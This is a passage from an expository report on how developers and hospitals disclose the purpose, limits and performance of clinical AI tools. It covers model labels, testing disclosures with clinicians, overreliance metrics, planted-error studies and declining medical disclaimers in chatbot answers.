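| Onboarding before first use | Typical errors, a strategy for disagreements, practice cases | Half an hour or more |
| Reminder at the moment of decision | The one fact that bears on this patient | Seconds, but for every case |

Duke's developers found that some physicians wanted more information than a label could hold, so they wrote a longer instruction manual for the mortality models. The label can stay short if the manual includes the statistical detail.

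Onboarding is better suited to teaching a strategy, which takes explanation and practice. Cai and colleagues prepared a slide deck for 20 pathologists who were about to grade prostate biopsies with and without AI help. It covered operating instructions, the data behind the assistant, the qualifications of the pathologists who had labelled the data, and the cases in which the assistant or pathologists tended to make mistakes. Detailed descriptions and graphs of the model's performance weren't enough, contrary to what the team had expected. Pathologists couldn't turn them into a strategy for using the assistant, partly because they didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of case.

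The team compared the assistant with general pathologists. The assistant was notably better at telling grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. Pathologists sometimes diagnosed group 2 when the cancer was group 1. The slides therefore advised anyone hesitating between the two to consider the assistant's answer carefully if it had chosen group 1. Participants rated this advice as the most useful part of the slides.

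Other facts were missing altogether. Pathologists wanted to know how the assistant handled crushed tissue, for example, but nobody had recorded which training samples were crushed. The team later labeled such cases, mainly to improve the model, and could then report how the assistant performed on them. Knowledge of the assistant's strangest errors was scattered among the engineers. For instance, the assistant might call half of a gland cancerous and the other half healthy, which no pathologist would do. Several participants found odd errors less startling if they had read about them first.

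People forget training, however. Cai and colleagues sent participants a short summary every week of the eight-week study, but only 9 of the 17 who completed the final survey mentioned the strategy for groups 1 and 2. With the assistant, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight (p = 0.003). Without it, the nine scored 71% and the other eight 69%, which was not a significant difference, so the nine were probably not just better pathologists. But the team made this comparison after the study had ended, and participants who paid more attention to the assistant may have been more likely both to benefit from it and to remember the strategy.

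Staff may also skip training. In *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026), a European interview study, one hospital's chief information officer said that physicians in particular did not complete the familiarisation that AI systems need. This is one manager's account, and the example was speech recognition. Training does take time, however. If 200 doctors each spend half an hour on onboarding, the hospital loses 100 hours of their time, and new staff will need the training too.

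A reminder on the screen avoids the problem of memory. A doctor on a general ward might see this beside a sepsis alert:

> About 3 in 10 alerts on this ward are correct. Nobody has tested the system on patients in their first two days after surgery.

Mozannar and colleagues' on-screen rules added about six seconds to each exam question. If the reminder takes that long to read, 100 alerts take ten minutes. The larger problem is that doctors stop reading them. Clinicians in the Dutch interviews disagreed about pop-ups for this reason, and thought people would ignore or forget disclaimers. The statement about surgery should therefore appear only when the patient has just had an operation.

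Some of the AI experts preferred to block predictions outside a model's scope. Several clinicians objected that they could judge the scope themselves, and one noted that some 72-year-olds are fitter than some people in their 60s. Even if the clinician is right about a patient's fitness, a model trained only on people under 70 still receives 72 as the age, and the clinician can't know how it will respond. A hospital could let clinicians override the block after reading the reason for it.

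### Keeping the information up to date

A label that is accurate when the hospital approves it can be wrong a year later, even if the model hasn't changed. On the general wards in the earlier example, 30% of alerts were correct. If the share of patients with sepsis falls from 5% to 2% and nothing else changes, only 14% of alerts will be correct. The AUC will stay the same, so a hospital that monitors only the AUC will miss the drop.

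Changes in local workflow can have similar effects. Duke's sepsis model uses laboratory results, so it would have less data if an emergency department started taking blood an hour later. If a hospital sent alerts to a nurse instead of a doctor, the instructions about who should act on them would be wrong.

Sendak and colleagues compare the label to the local data on antibiotic resistance that doctors use to choose a drug. They say each hospital should have its own performance figures, and a new hospital needs a new label. This advice applied even within Duke's health system, where the sepsis model went live at the main hospital's emergency department in November 2018 and at two others in June 2019. Sendak and colleagues also propose that a committee approve the model and its label, much as hospital committees oversee medicines, and that every user be able to see the version number and a record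 of changes.

SMART lets anyone check whether a card has changed. The software computes a short code from the card's contents and stores it on a blockchain, a public record whose past entries nobody can alter. Someone who downloads the card can recompute the code and compare it with the stored one. A match proves that the file is the one the developer registered, but not that its contents are true.

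Developers can correct a SMART card during review. After publication, a larger change, such as a new algorithm, requires a new card linked to the old one. The COPD example includes a maintenance plan with quarterly checks. Its developers would revalidate the model if prevalence shifted by more than 10% or the AUC fell below 0.72.

The platform requires developers to withdraw the old card before creating its successor, which could confuse hospitals that upgrade slowly. For example, organisations that kept Epic's first sepsis model after the second came out would have needed a current card for the old version, with their own figures on it. Updates are also unwelcome in themselves. Goerss and colleagues found that clinicians tend to want stable tools, while suppliers keep revising them. A hospital that changes the model should at least tell doctors which of their habits no longer apply, since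 few will compare two versions of a label.

### Empty and vague fields

None of these formats helps if developers leave out the important parts. Moon and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by the news site STAT, which looked at 161 AI medical devices that US regulators had recently cleared. Companies had disclosed the racial breakdown of the training data for only 7 of them, and the gender breakdown for only 13. Moon and colleagues also cite a study of AI mental health products in which 68% of the apps had a publicly accessible privacy policy and 11.2% mentioned using people's health data to train AI. Disclosure may have improved since 2021, but the STAT figures show how little a buyer could learn when companies didn't have to fill in a standard form.

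Even a completed form can be uninformative. AI experts interviewed by Mingels and colleagues said developers often underused the limitations sections or filled them in too vaguely. One said that developers without much clinical background struggle to judge which problems are critical. The experts recommended writing warnings together with clinicians and looking for likely misuses during prototype tests. Developers may also have a commercial reason to be vague. Moon and colleagues concede that some will be reluctant to publish unfavourable information, and that using their label is voluntary.

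A doctor who sees a blank field on a label can't tell whether the developer found no problem, never looked, or forgot to fill it in. Sendak and colleagues accept that some sections of a label will remain empty until there is evidence. On the mental health label, developers are supposed to state when they have no research behind a product. The same rule would make a sepsis label more useful to a doctor whose patient is just out of surgery, because she would read "not tested on surgical patients" where she might otherwise find a blank.

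## Testing disclosure with users

A label can be accurate and complete and still make no difference to what a doctor does. She might never open it, or she might read it in March and forget it by June. To find out, someone has to test it with the people who will use it. A test can ask five questions, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Question | Method | What a good result leaves open |
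|---|---|---|
| Did users open the disclosure? | Usage logs | Whether they read it |
| Did they understand it? | Comprehension questions | Whether they will think of it when a case comes up |
| Did they apply it to the right cases? | Simulated cases with planted errors | Whether they would have done the same without it |
| Did they decide better? | Randomised comparison of people with and without the disclosure | Whether it works on a busy ward |
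| Did the people affected fare better? | Randomised trial in practice | Whether the result holds in other hospitals |

The weaker tests are still useful for explaining a failure. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alerts link to a label. If 30% of doctors open it, 70% of those understand it, and half of those notice when a warning applies, only about one doctor in ten can benefit (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 10.5%). A randomised comparison might then find no effect. Without usage logs, the hospital might rewrite the label when the main problem is that few doctors open it.

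A disclosure that works at one stage may not work at the next. In the exam-question experiments, lessons helped people better predict when the AI would fail but didn't improve their answers.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

Many researchers ask users how much they trust a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI. Of the 57 studies that explicitly measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports, such as survey answers.

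Researchers can't answer any of the five questions by asking users to rate their trust. A doctor may trust software more because its label looks professional, even if she hasn't read the label. Two doctors may rate their trust at four out of five, though one accepts every alert and the other checks the kinds the label warns about. A doctor who distrusts the software may still follow it because she has no time to check it.

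A good warning makes users more sceptical of some outputs and leaves them confident in the rest, so their overall trust rating might rise, fall or stay the same. Trust ratings can help explain why people behaved as they did, but researchers have to observe the behaviour separately.

### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

If researchers know the correct answer to every case, they can calculate two rates:

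- Overreliance = wrong AI answers that users accept ÷ all wrong AI answers.
- Underreliance = right AI answers that users reject ÷ all right AI answers.

Suppose users judge 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI system that is right in 80 of them. Researchers test the system with no warning, a general warning and a specific warning. The figures below are invented.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
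|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 72% | 90% |

In a yes-or-no case, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Without a warning, users get 80 cases right, because they accept 76 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones. The general warning reduces overreliance from 80% to 60%, but accuracy falls to 72% because users reject four more of the AI's wrong answers and 12 more of its right ones.

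The trade-off depends on how accurate the AI is:

final accuracy = AI accuracy × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − AI accuracy) × (1 − overreliance)

When the AI is right 80% of the time, each percentage point of underreliance lowers accuracy as much as four points of overreliance. When it is right 95% of the time, each point lowers accuracy as much as 19 points of overreliance. A warning that makes people doubt everything is therefore likely to do the most harm to accuracy when the system is usually right.

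Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in medicine they are seldom equally bad. In this example, the general warning would be better than no warning only if accepting a wrong answer did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true if the wrong answer meant missing a case of sepsis, so researchers should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before they see the results.

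### Agreement and influence

A user can accept a wrong answer without being influenced by it. Suppose that, in 10 of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, users would have made the same mistake on their own. Without a warning, they accept 16 wrong answers, but the AI has changed their minds in only 6 cases. A warning might help with those 6, but users may need more knowledge of the task to avoid the other 10 mistakes.

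Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of handling this problem:

- The traditional view, which ten studies took, compares only the AI's answer with the user's final answer, as in the table above.
- The appropriateness view, also in ten studies, looks at cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance measures how often users switch from their own wrong answer to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong.
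- The dominance view, in two studies, asks whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

In the example, users start with the right answer in 10 of the cases the AI gets wrong and keep it in four, so their relative self-reliance is 40%. The traditional measure, however, gives an overreliance rate of 80%.

To calculate relative reliance, researchers need to know what users thought before they saw the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies, people therefore answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert may not have formed an opinion yet. Having to answer first could make study participants more careful than that doctor would be.

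Raees and Papangelis found that 13 studies measured overreliance but only 8 measured underreliance. The general warning in the example would have looked like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. Some studies also reported how often users agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether they were right to do so.

The review gives little guidance about clinicians, since 20 of the 22 studies had lay participants. About a third used a simulated AI, and most examined single encounters instead of reliance that develops over months. Raees and Papangelis add that these measures suit advice that someone can accept or reject as a whole, and that researchers may need different ones for generated text with no single correct version.

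### Planted errors in mammography

Researchers can directly test whether users catch a system's mistakes by planting some. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each image, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings on breast images, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

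Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group:

| Average experience with mammography | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

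Even the most experienced group misclassified more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The least experienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they gave the system a median score of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own skill a score of two. The system was wrong on 12 of the 50 images.

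These figures are not overreliance rates. Because BI-RADS has several categories, a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong category. The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misclassified anyway.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the error rate was far higher than in clinical use. But planting errors at a realistic rate would require each radiologist to read many more images. If a system were wrong on 5% of images, each radiologist would have to read 240 to see 12 errors.

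In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, whereas Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal 19 times out of 30 without AI and 7 times with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 normal ratings both with and without AI. The samples were small, but the comparison shows more clearly that the false marks changed the inexperienced readers' judgments.

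A system can also mislead users by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A test that includes only false alarms would not detect this effect.

Researchers could test a disclosure by adapting the design of Dratsch and colleagues, whose study did not include one. Suppose the software often chose too high a category for women with dense breast tissue. Researchers could warn only half the radiologists about this, then show all of them cases with right and wrong suggestions for both dense and other breasts. If the warned radiologists rejected more suggestions for dense breasts, including the right ones, they would have learned to distrust the system on those cases without learning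 to recognise its errors. If they accepted more wrong suggestions for other breasts, the warning would have made them too confident in the system on those cases.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists safeguards the researchers considered, including showing how confident the system is and teaching users how it reasons. Training alone may not be enough. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

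### A biased model with its reasoning on display

Clinicians might catch more of a model's errors if they could see what it had based its answer on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was to be the cause.

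Each participant assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model used for three of those six. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one such model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced the model.

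| | Change from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps made a difference of only 2.3 percentage points, not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have helped somewhat, but probably not enough to undo the harm. Some highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in people over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise they had nothing to do with pneumonia, and conclude that the model was using them as a sign of age.

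A disclosure could have told her that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, so that she didn't have to work it out herself. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a statement, though their design would suit that test well because it includes a baseline, random assignment and planted errors. The developer would have to know about the bias before anyone could write the warning.

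### The precedent of the drug facts box

Labels for medicines have been tested more directly. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch at Dartmouth evaluated the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares outcomes for people in clinical trials who did and did not take a drug. It is different from the panel on over-the-counter medicines that inspired Duke's Model Facts label. Schwartz and Woloshin explain in *The Drug Facts Box* (2013) that US drug advertisements list side effects but usually give no figures for how well a drug works.

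Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes two randomised trials that the Dartmouth team ran with members of the public and published in 2009. In one, 109 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with a facts box for each, while 122 saw the same advertisements with the standard text on risks. The drugs had invented names but real data, and one worked much better than the other. Among people who saw the boxes, 70% recognised that the better drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the others.

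The second trial concerned drugs for preventing heart disease. With the boxes, 72% of participants correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

Much of the difference arose because the control group's material didn't say how effective the drug was. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a 2020 trial, points out that most studies of fact boxes did not give the control group the same information in another form, so it's unclear how much the table itself helped. The Dartmouth trials show that adding clear figures can greatly improve understanding, but not whether a table is better than a well-written paragraph or whether patients became healthier.

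An AI label might help clinicians less. A patient reading about heartburn drugs can take her time comparing two boxes, but a doctor has to remember the label, recognise a patient it applies to, and weigh it against everything else she knows about him.

The team also tested whether other people could write the boxes. In 2007, seven medical reviewers from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, drafted boxes using a handbook, and the team then revised the handbook. Developers of AI labels could run a similar test, since the limitations section is often filled in vaguely.

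Good results did not lead quickly to adoption. An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended requiring the boxes, but by 2013 the agency was asking for at least three to five more years to decide, according to Schwartz and Woloshin. In 2026 Woloshin was still arguing for them in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which he co-wrote.

### Randomised tests of AI labels

An equivalent test for AI would give some clinicians a system with a label and others the same system without one, then compare their decisions. The papers that introduced Duke's Model Facts label, the SMART card and the mental health label include no such trial, but someone may have run one elsewhere.

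Other experiments, mostly with people recruited online, have tested single parts of a label, such as an accuracy figure or a description of typical failures.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* came closer to testing a label, because one group of participants saw figures on the algorithm's performance. But all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct, so a group that accepted everything would have got a perfect score. Researchers can use this design to measure how often people reject good advice, but not whether the figures help them catch mistakes.

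Researchers have studied explanations of individual outputs more than labels. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies of such explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment, randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without AI or with one of three styles of AI output. The same design would work for testing labels, with groups that received no label, a general warning or a full label.

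### Usability testing

Manufacturers of medical devices already use a cheaper method, the usability test, to find out whether people can use a product safely. They ask people like the intended users to carry out realistic tasks while observers record mistakes, hesitation and near misses. Afterwards, they ask each participant what caused any difficulty. Early rounds help the manufacturer improve the design and instructions, and a final round checks whether people can perform the safety-critical tasks.

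Developers could test a label for sepsis software the same way. A nurse might receive an alert about a simulated patient two days after surgery, with the label one click away. Observers would see whether she opened it, found the statement that nobody had tested the system on such patients, and changed what she did next. If she took "not validated in post-operative populations" to mean that the patient needed no check, the developer would know to rewrite the sentence.

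Tests with small groups can reveal such problems but give only a rough idea of how common they are. If 10% of nurses would misread a sentence, a test with 15 nurses has a 79% chance of including at least one who would (1 − 0.9¹⁵). But if one of the 15 misreads it, the true rate could be 2% or 25%. Usability tests also usually have no comparison group, so they can't show that people decide better with the label than without it.

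### Letting users define the requirements

Usability testing starts with a draft, but someone first has to decide what belongs in it. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, argue that regulators and technical experts usually make that decision without the people who will use the information. At Geneva University Hospitals, they recruited 31 people, including clinicians, patients, carers, medical students and software developers, for six workshops of about an hour each:

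1. Participants answered open questions about AI and transparency, without any introduction to the subject.
2. They sorted 26 possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory.
3. They rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five roles, from a public chatbot to a system that recommends treatment.
4. They repeated the ratings after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what technical explanations can and can't do.
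5. Lawyers answered their questions about liability, consent and other matters.
6. They judged concrete proposals for meeting each requirement.

Participants gave their highest rating to being able to ask for a human to review an automated decision, which 84% called essential. Explaining the main factors behind a result, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence were each called essential by 68%. Participants wanted more transparency for treatment decisions (more than 7.7 out of 10) than for a public information tool (about 6.5). The briefing barely changed their ratings. Of 151 evaluations of proposed solutions, 79 were acceptances without changes and two were rejections. One rejected proposal was to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan.

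The method can catch problems that a technical team would miss, and the team has published its materials so other hospitals can repeat it. But people don't always ask for what would improve their decisions. Human review, for example, is a safeguard, not information about a system's purpose, limits or performance. A reviewer who doesn't know where the system fails may repeat its mistake. The panel was also a small group of volunteers, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues stress that the ratings are stated preferences, not measurements of reliance.

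They propose adding the accepted solutions to AI tools the hospital already uses and measuring whether staff rely on the tools more appropriately. They also call for randomised trials to test whether the extra transparency benefits patients, using outcomes such as patients' own reports of their health or the time until a treatment fails.

### Measuring the effect on patients

Few researchers follow the effects of AI as far as patients' outcomes. Strong and colleagues found 26 studies of AI in treatment decisions and planning, but only four judged success by clinical outcomes in real care.

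Large trials are possible, however. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The researchers also found that cancers appeared between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial was not designed to show whether fewer women died.

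MASAI tested an AI system but didn't test how users' knowledge of the system affected results. A trial of disclosure would give both groups the same system and only one group the label. Hospitals would probably need to assign whole wards to one group or the other, because doctors on the same ward would tell each other about the warnings.

The difference in outcomes could be very small. Suppose 20% of patients with a sepsis alert die, and a label changes the treatment of 50 in every 1,000, saving five of them. The death rate would fall from 20% to 19.5%. A trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it assigned whole wards instead of individual patients. Saving five lives per 1,000 patients would be a large benefit from a page of text, but most trials would be too small to detect it.

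Researchers could instead measure how soon patients with sepsis receive antibiotics and how many patients without sepsis receive them unnecessarily. A study of these outcomes should need fewer patients, because a label would change treatment more often than it would change who survives. Researchers need to measure both, since a label that makes doctors ignore more alerts would reduce unnecessary antibiotics but delay treatment for some patients who need it.

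## AI assistants that describe their own purpose and limits

A label for sepsis software describes one model that does one task. The doctor on the ward could also ask a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, about the same patient, then have it check a drug dose and draft a letter to his family. No single positive predictive value can cover all these tasks, because the assistant's accuracy varies with the question and, as Google's test with easy questions showed, even between attempts at the same question.

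An assistant's answers can also contain disclosures. When a doctor asks about a dose, the answer might include a statement that the assistant is not a doctor, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or advice to ask a pharmacist. She sees these words while making the decision, which is seldom true of a label, and they can address her exact question. But the same process generated both the dose and the caveat. No hospital committee approved the wording, and it may be missing the next time she asks.

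### A purpose statement for a system that answers almost anything

The five parts of an intended-use statement are hard to fill in for an assistant. Its task is whatever the user asks for, its users are the general public, and it has no particular patient population. Its role changes between conversations, since one person uses it to prepare for an appointment and another uses it instead of going to one. A developer can list out-of-scope uses for users or try to build those limits into the model's behaviour.

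OpenAI publishes how it intends its models to behave in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version included a rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Regulated advice is advice that normally requires a licence, as in medicine or law. The distinction is hard to maintain in conversation. "Mild fever is common after bowel surgery" is information, but a patient who has just described his own fever may take it as advice to stay at home.

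OpenAI moved further into medicine in November 2026, when it began offering developers versions of its models configured for healthcare, some of which can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). A model can cite evidence without breaking a rule against regulated advice. But a company that builds a product for ward doctors on one of these models has to write the purpose statement itself, for a model it did not train. Information about the model's weaknesses has to pass from OpenAI to that company, and then to the hospital, before it can reach a doctor.

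The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from an assistant's errors, along with giving users what they need to "make their own informed decisions" (OpenAI, 2025). An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

These rules describe a goal. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. A user can't infer from the Model Spec that a particular answer will mention a particular limit. To find out how often answers mention that limit, someone has to check a large number of them.

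### Counting disclaimers in medical answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, studied medical safety messaging in models released between 2022 and 2025. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Between February and April 2025, they submitted every item to each suitable model three times.

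A disclaimer had to state that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Sharma and colleagues searched for such phrases automatically and reviewed answers by hand. They did not count advice to see a doctor, because it says nothing about the model's own limits. For the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell steeply:

| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
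|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changed from year to year, so the yearly averages are not directly comparable. However, the figure also fell across OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. Weighting it and the three other 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%. Disclaimers for images became rare at the other companies, but probably not across the whole field.

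The researchers sent their questions to the models through the interfaces that programmers use. This method would miss any standing notice on a chatbot's website that the chatbot can make mistakes.

A later study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), used 19 fictional mental health cases, each written in three versions: a clinician's notes on a patient, a relative's description and the person's own account. The researchers asked 41 models for recommendations, and another language model classified the 35,055 answers. About 11% of the answers included a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified, and 85% included advice to see a professional. The second figure may be too high, because human coders found such advice in 74% of a sample of 200 answers, compared with the classifier's 85%.

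The results for a few recent models, when the person described their own problem, show how far the two kinds of statement have separated:

| Model | Advised seeing a professional | Said it was not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

The 11% does not mean that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025, because Flathers and colleagues used different questions. All of them were about mental health, a topic on which disclaimers were relatively common in the earlier study. A few models also account for much of the total, since 21 of the 41 included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers.

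The wording of the case changed the disclosures too. Answers to patients and relatives advised seeing a professional 95% of the time, compared with 66% for answers to clinicians. Some difference is sensible, because clinicians have less need for that advice. But an assistant usually can't check who is typing, so a patient who pastes in a line from her medical notes might get the answer meant for clinicians, with fewer cautions.

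### Lost protection or less clutter

Sharma and colleagues regard the decline as dangerous because people may mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved, and then delay treatment or treat themselves badly. Across the image tests, the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64), but even an accurate model makes mistakes. Disclaimers were also scarce where an error could do the most harm, appearing in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions over all the years. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is.

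The decline in disclaimers looks less worrying if users were ignoring them anyway. "I am not a doctor" is a general warning that most chatbot users presumably know already. Kıyak and colleagues tested a similar warning, that ChatGPT can make mistakes, in a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to reach a diagnosis. The warning did not change how much the students followed ChatGPT's advice, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026).

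Older disclaimers were also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) examined answers that supported false health claims, 100 from each of several models. Only 25% of ChatGPT's and 28% of GPT-4's included a generic recommendation to consult medical professionals. Most of the answers from these two models also hedged at length without taking a clear stance on the claim, so readers might have noticed some doubt.

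Neither counting study measured what users did, so neither can show whether the missing sentences had protected anyone. The loss is probably small for adults who already know what a chatbot is, but it could be larger for children or for people who believe a clinician reviews the answers. Users can act on advice to see a professional, but if nearly every answer includes it, it can't help someone decide whether to go to hospital tonight or make an appointment for next week.

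### What disclaimers and hedges do to users' decisions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people think before they follow an assistant's advice. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars, in which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice wrong half the time. One group saw it unaltered, and the others saw one of three versions:

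- A standing disclaimer at the end of every answer, which reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem.
- Highlighting in red or pink on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote them.
- An implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the conclusion.

For the logic questions, the results below cover cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. The last column is the first column divided by the second, so a higher number means people were better at telling good advice from bad.

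| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three versions made people less likely to follow wrong advice. With the highlighting and the implicit answer, people also followed less of the right advice, although those drops were not statistically significant. The disclaimer was the only version to improve the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). It was also the only version in which people gained less confidence from following wrong advice than right advice.

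The plainest of the three did surprisingly well, but the evidence is weak. The disclaimer did not improve the ratio for the jars, and none of the versions significantly changed final accuracy on either task. With several comparisons on each task, one result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing it with longer use, as they do with alarms, and suggest it may work best for new or occasional users.

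Highlighting low-probability words in red doesn't necessarily show where the facts are doubtful, because a low probability may mean only that the model could have phrased the sentence another way. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and spent longer on it.

A hedge in the answer itself is easier to understand. Microsoft suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to follow its guideline on making clear how well a system works. The suggestion draws on an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. For two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". Everyone could also search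 the internet.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the impersonal ones had effects too small to be significant. The group without AI still did best. Nearly everyone in that group searched the internet, while people shown an AI answer seldom did.

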